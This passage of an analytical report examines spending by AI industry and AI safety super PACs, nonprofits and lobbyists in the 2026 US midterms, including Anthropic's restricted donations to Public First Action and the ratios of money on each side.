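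Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI that threatens jobs. That would explain why the network held back, although Leading the Future did not give its reasons. Or it may always have planned to spend mainly on likely winners, as Fairshake does.

The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Citation Needed now lists $5.2 million in spending for Graham, probably because it includes additional filings.

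The donors behind some of this late spending have not yet been disclosed. On December 1, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed that Building the Future had spent $2.51 million, all of it for Graham, but the tracker's data on the committee's receipts ended on September 30, when it had received nothing. Near an election, super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but they report their donors later. By early December, the trackers showed no post-election reports from AI super PACs, so the totals for money raised and left over may still change.

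### Did the money work?

Super PACs often cite their win rates, which a network can raise by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. A Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

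Leading the Future also spent this way. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in the Texas primaries in March. President Trump had endorsed both, and both won more than half the vote, so neither faced a run-off. Both count as wins, but they are weak evidence that the advertising mattered. The money may still have helped the donors if it earned them the goodwill of future members of Congress.

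The results look different when races are weighted by spending instead of counted equally, as they are in the win rate. Leading the Future spent $13.4 million, or 36 percent of its federal spending, on its two largest efforts, opposing Bores and supporting Graham. One succeeded and the other failed. White found that most of the combined crypto and AI super PAC money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

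Those losses do not show that AI money hurt candidates, either. Voters were clearly hostile to data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. The Intercept also cites a Data for Progress poll in which about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, paid for the poll. The question also told respondents about the AI backing, which many voters never learn of because an ad about a "MAGA warrior", for example, does not reveal that an AI investor paid for it.

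Republicans in general also did badly in November. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, SLF PAC, a Republican Senate group, spent $345 million in decided races, but only 3 percent of it backed winners, while all of the $281.5 million spent by the Democratic group WinSenate did. Graham might have lost because of the national swing, her association with data centres, her opponent's campaign or some combination. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion on decided general-election races, over 300 times Leading the Future's share, which makes any effect of the AI money even harder to detect. A better test would compare similar races with and without the AI networks' advertising, but the networks chose their races partly by who they expected to win, and they entered very few close ones in November.

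Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". This overstates the evidence, since most Republicans whom either AI camp backed in the closest races lost, and Public First's largest investment, in Bores, had failed in June. White reports that the crypto and AI industries deny that they lost the midterms. In October, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

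Altman may be right about votes, but a super PAC can also influence politicians who never face its ads. White argues that much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November defeats have weakened that leverage. Campaign finance filings cannot measure this influence because they do not record which candidates decided to say nothing about AI.

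## What safety advocates have to spend, and how the totals compare

Most of the money behind Public First's super PACs came from its nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not publish its donors. On June 30, 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that attack candidates who favour regulation. The tax return that would confirm the group's total is not due until 2027.

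Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly named large donor. It gave $20 million in February and announced a second $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing more by the end of June, so the July money should come on top of the $80 million. That would bring the total above $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent.

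Some of the nonprofit's money shows up later in FEC filings, when it reaches a super PAC. By September 30, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the network's Democratic arm (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026), $7.9 million to its Republican arm (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026) and $1 million to the lead committee (Transformer, *Public First*, 2026). The three committees reported receipts of $34.1 million, but $4.4 million of that was transfers from the lead committee to the other two. Of the roughly $29.7 million that came from outside the super PACs, the nonprofit gave 82 percent.

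Named individuals gave most of the rest. Anthropic employees gave about $3.4 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and almost as much from the researcher Peter Lofgren. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000. Transformer's tracker groups donors by the employer they list (*About This Tracker*), so these gifts appear under company names although the companies did not make them.

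Public First Action's reliance on anonymous money is awkward because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, while Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit then channelling money into super PACs. Leading the Future also has an anonymous channel, Build American AI, but it is not the group's main way of influencing elections. Cohen told Transformer that Public First's arrangement "seems pretty standard".

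### What Anthropic's restriction settles

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It didn't say whether the money could go to election advertising, and many news outlets assumed it would. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that the company had barred this use. Anthropic disclosed the limit only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. In July, Anthropic (2026) said the restriction covers both gifts and applies to federal, state and local races.

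The numbers are consistent with Public First Action having kept to this. By the end of June it had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, more than twice the $24.3 million it had sent to super PACs by the end of September, so it did not need Anthropic's money to fund them.

But money is fungible, so the gifts may still have helped the election effort. Suppose the group had planned to spend $20 million of its unrestricted money on public education. Once Anthropic paid for that work, the group could move its own $20 million to elections without breaking the terms of the gift. If the group instead spent the gift on additional education, the gift added nothing to its election budget. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the group's internal plans. When Transformer asked what portion of its contributions could go to elections, a spokesman did not answer.

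Tax law also links Anthropic's $40 million to the super PAC money. Transformer notes that the law is usually interpreted as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending. A group that gives $24.3 million to super PACs must therefore spend more than that on other things. Anthropic's $40 million can't fund election work, so spending it would by itself keep the $24.3 million below half.

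Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, even though it could help him in an election year.

Transformer argued that the confusion over Anthropic's gift had helped Public First. Politicians and other donors believed that a fast-growing AI company was backing its super PACs, which made the network look like a match for Leading the Future before it had spent much. In April, when the network's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending, Transformer concluded that Public First might turn out to be "a paper tiger". By December 1 they had spent $26.4 million, so the restriction did not keep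 the network out of the elections.

### Lobbying groups and foundations

Safety groups that lobby Congress have far smaller budgets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the largest with a multi-year lobbying figure available, spent $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, according to Legis1, a political news and data service. That is about $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter. Its three main outside firms received $980,000. If Legis1 counted those fees twice, the true quarterly average is nearer $250,000. Legis1 places the group between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of human extinction, so a strict definition of safety advocacy might exclude this spending.

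The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) founded in 2023, works on policies to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It had two employees and spent $139,139 in its first year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024 its revenue rose to $3.58 million and its expenses to $2.39 million, according to Siviq, a nonprofit data site that took the figures from the fund's tax return. Those expenses, which cover research and events as well as lobbying, were slightly more than Meta spent on federal lobbying in an average month of 2025.

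Allegiance Strategies (2026), a lobbying firm, reported receiving $30,000 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity, for the second quarter of 2026. One lobbyist handled the account. The report lists more than twenty bills, many of them introduced in 2023 or 2024 and long expired, which suggests that the firm copies its list from one quarter to the next.

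Brendan Steinhauser, who told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation, also lobbies. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists him and two colleagues as lobbyists on the defence bill, chip export controls and a bill requiring companies to report AI's effects on jobs.

The safety side also has lobbyists with experience in Congress. Two of the seven lobbyists named in a *Lobbying Report* signed by Jeffrey H. Starr (2026) are former members, and one of the two, Chris Stewart, co-founded Public First Action. The report lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its subjects. The lobbyists asked for federal money for research on keeping AI systems under control, and for a permanent legal basis for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

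Foundations fund much of the wider field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute both make grants for work on AI risk, but their grant totals would be a poor measure of advocacy spending. Some of the money supports technical research, such as studying how a model arrives at its answers, which may make AI safer without changing any law. Grants to policy charities are more relevant, but most of that money may pay for research that tax law does not treat as lobbying. A fair estimate would have to classify each grant and avoid counting advocacy grants twice, since they also appear in the recipients' budgets.

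The known lobbying budgets leave out the Future of Life Institute's own lobbying and the work of Encode and ControlAI, two groups that also campaign for stricter AI rules.

Public Citizen's count of non-corporate lobbying doesn't separate out AI safety advocates. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,094 non-corporate lobbyist–client pairs in 2025, but these include universities and unions. The American Security Fund, Steinhauser's group and the client in the Starr report together account for eleven pairs. Even if safety advocates had ten times as many, they would make up only about a tenth of the non-corporate total.

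### Comparing the totals

The ratio of industry money to safety money depends on what is counted. The table compares the two election networks, except in the last row, which compares two companies with one advocacy group.

| Measure | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced fundraising, April and June 2026 | $140 million | $80 million | 1.75 to 1 |
| The same, without Anthropic's first gift | $140 million | $60 million | 2.3 to 1 |
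| Super PAC receipts from outside each network | $75.9 million | $29.7 million | 2.6 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | about $8.2 million | $13.1 million to $15 million | 0.5 or 0.6 to 1 |
| Quarterly lobbying: OpenAI and Nvidia against Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.45 million | $350,000 to $400,000 | 6 or 7 to 1 |

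The fundraising ratio compares claims made more than two months apart. Axios reported Leading the Future's $140 million in April, and that figure may include the $25 million that the Brockmans promised and did not pay. Without that $25 million, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. Counting the full $140 million plus the $100 million that Innovation Council Action has pledged raises the ratio to 3 to 1. Both sides' totals also include nonprofit money that may never be spent on elections.

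The filed receipts are firmer evidence, but they can mislead because donor reports come later than spending reports. In the summer of 2026, Citation Needed showed $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's super PACs, while Citation Needed's *Public First* showed only $12.9 million for the rival network, a ratio of almost 6 to 1. Yet the same page showed that Public First's committees had already spent $23.3 million, which means much of the money had yet to appear in donor reports.

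Spending is much closer than fundraising because Leading the Future kept a large reserve. The spending ratio is 1.4 to 1, or 1.6 to 1 using the lower total of about $24 million that Public First had spent by late October.

Bores's race is also much of the reason the two totals are nearly equal. More than half of Public First's election spending went to Bores, and Sledge and Stan both found that it outspent Leading the Future in that race. In all other races, Leading the Future spent $29.4 million and Public First spent $11.3 million, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. A member of Congress elsewhere who was weighing a vote on AI would have had good reason to think the industry network had more to spend.

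The lobbying ratio is the least reliable of the ratios because it compares the two companies' spending in the second quarter of 2026 with the advocacy group's average over nearly two years. Adding Meta's lobbying for that quarter pushes the ratio above 20 to 1, but Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The ratio would fall if more safety groups were included and rise if Microsoft, Google and the trade associations were. Industry's lead in lobbying is still probably larger than its lead in election spending, because the safety groups with known budgets are so small that adding several more like them would not close the gap.

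### Where to count Anthropic

All these comparisons depend on which side Anthropic is counted on. The Campaign Legal Center includes the company in "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors with a financial interest in how the government regulates AI. It attributes at least $180 million to this group and describes the money as meant to elect candidates who will advance the group's preferred policies. Reuters likewise described Anthropic's July gift as the AI sector's latest attempt to influence policy.

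The total overstates election money because more than a fifth of it is Anthropic's restricted $40 million. The large gifts on public record add up to $115 million, including Anthropic's, $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans. The other $65 million may include pledges or money from Meta, which funds its own political committees.

A similar figure appears in *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post by the creator of a volunteer-built voter guide. It says that AI companies and investors put roughly $185 million into the midterms through competing committees. The post appeared when Public First's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million, months before Anthropic's second gift. The two totals therefore cannot rest on the same donations, so their closeness is not good evidence that either is right.

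The filings do not support Citation Needed's description of Public First's super PACs as funded chiefly by Anthropic. Named Anthropic employees supplied about 11 percent of the super PACs' outside money, and the super PACs could not use the company's own gifts. The nonprofit's anonymous donors could include more Anthropic employees, but they could also include people with no connection to the company.

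The more serious objection concerns Anthropic's motives. Citation Needed reports critics' view that the company promotes policies that would help its business. A common version of this argument is that safety rules impose fixed costs, such as outside evaluations and compliance staff, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford more easily than a startup. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a *Washington Examiner* column (Carney, 2026), calls big business "the father of the regulations". On this view, the large companies don't need to capture a regulator, because they helped design the rules.

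Anthropic replies that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It says that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small companies the cost. In July it also called for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for government to slow or block the release of dangerous models, all of which would apply to Anthropic itself.

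This answers only the simplest form of the objection. A smaller developer would face the full cost just as its models became good enough to compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It defends both on national security grounds, but they would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A policy can serve both the public and the company that proposes it, so the benefit to Anthropic does not show which reason came first.

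Safety advocates instead complain that Anthropic's proposals are too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

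The leaked bill seems inconsistent with the idea that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to crush smaller rivals, since its weak rules would not do that. It is more consistent with wanting one modest federal law instead of many state ones, a commercial motive that Leading the Future's backers share. But the bill could also be a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress might pass. In February the company had said it opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, so it disagrees with other safety advocates partly about how strong those safeguards must be.

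Anthropic belongs with the industry in a count of corporate money in politics, but its gifts to Public First Action belong on the safety side in a count of money behind stronger AI rules, because that group campaigns for such rules whatever its donors' motives. Moving the first $20 million to the industry side would raise the industry's fundraising from 1.75 times the safety side's to 2.7 times.

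Where Anthropic is counted affects the lobbying totals even more. It spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about five times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spends in an average quarter. Counting Anthropic with OpenAI and Nvidia would raise the industry's lead over that group to at least 11 to 1, while counting it with the safety side would bring the two sides almost level. Neither result is quite right, because some of Anthropic's lobbying concerned its dispute with the Trump administration.
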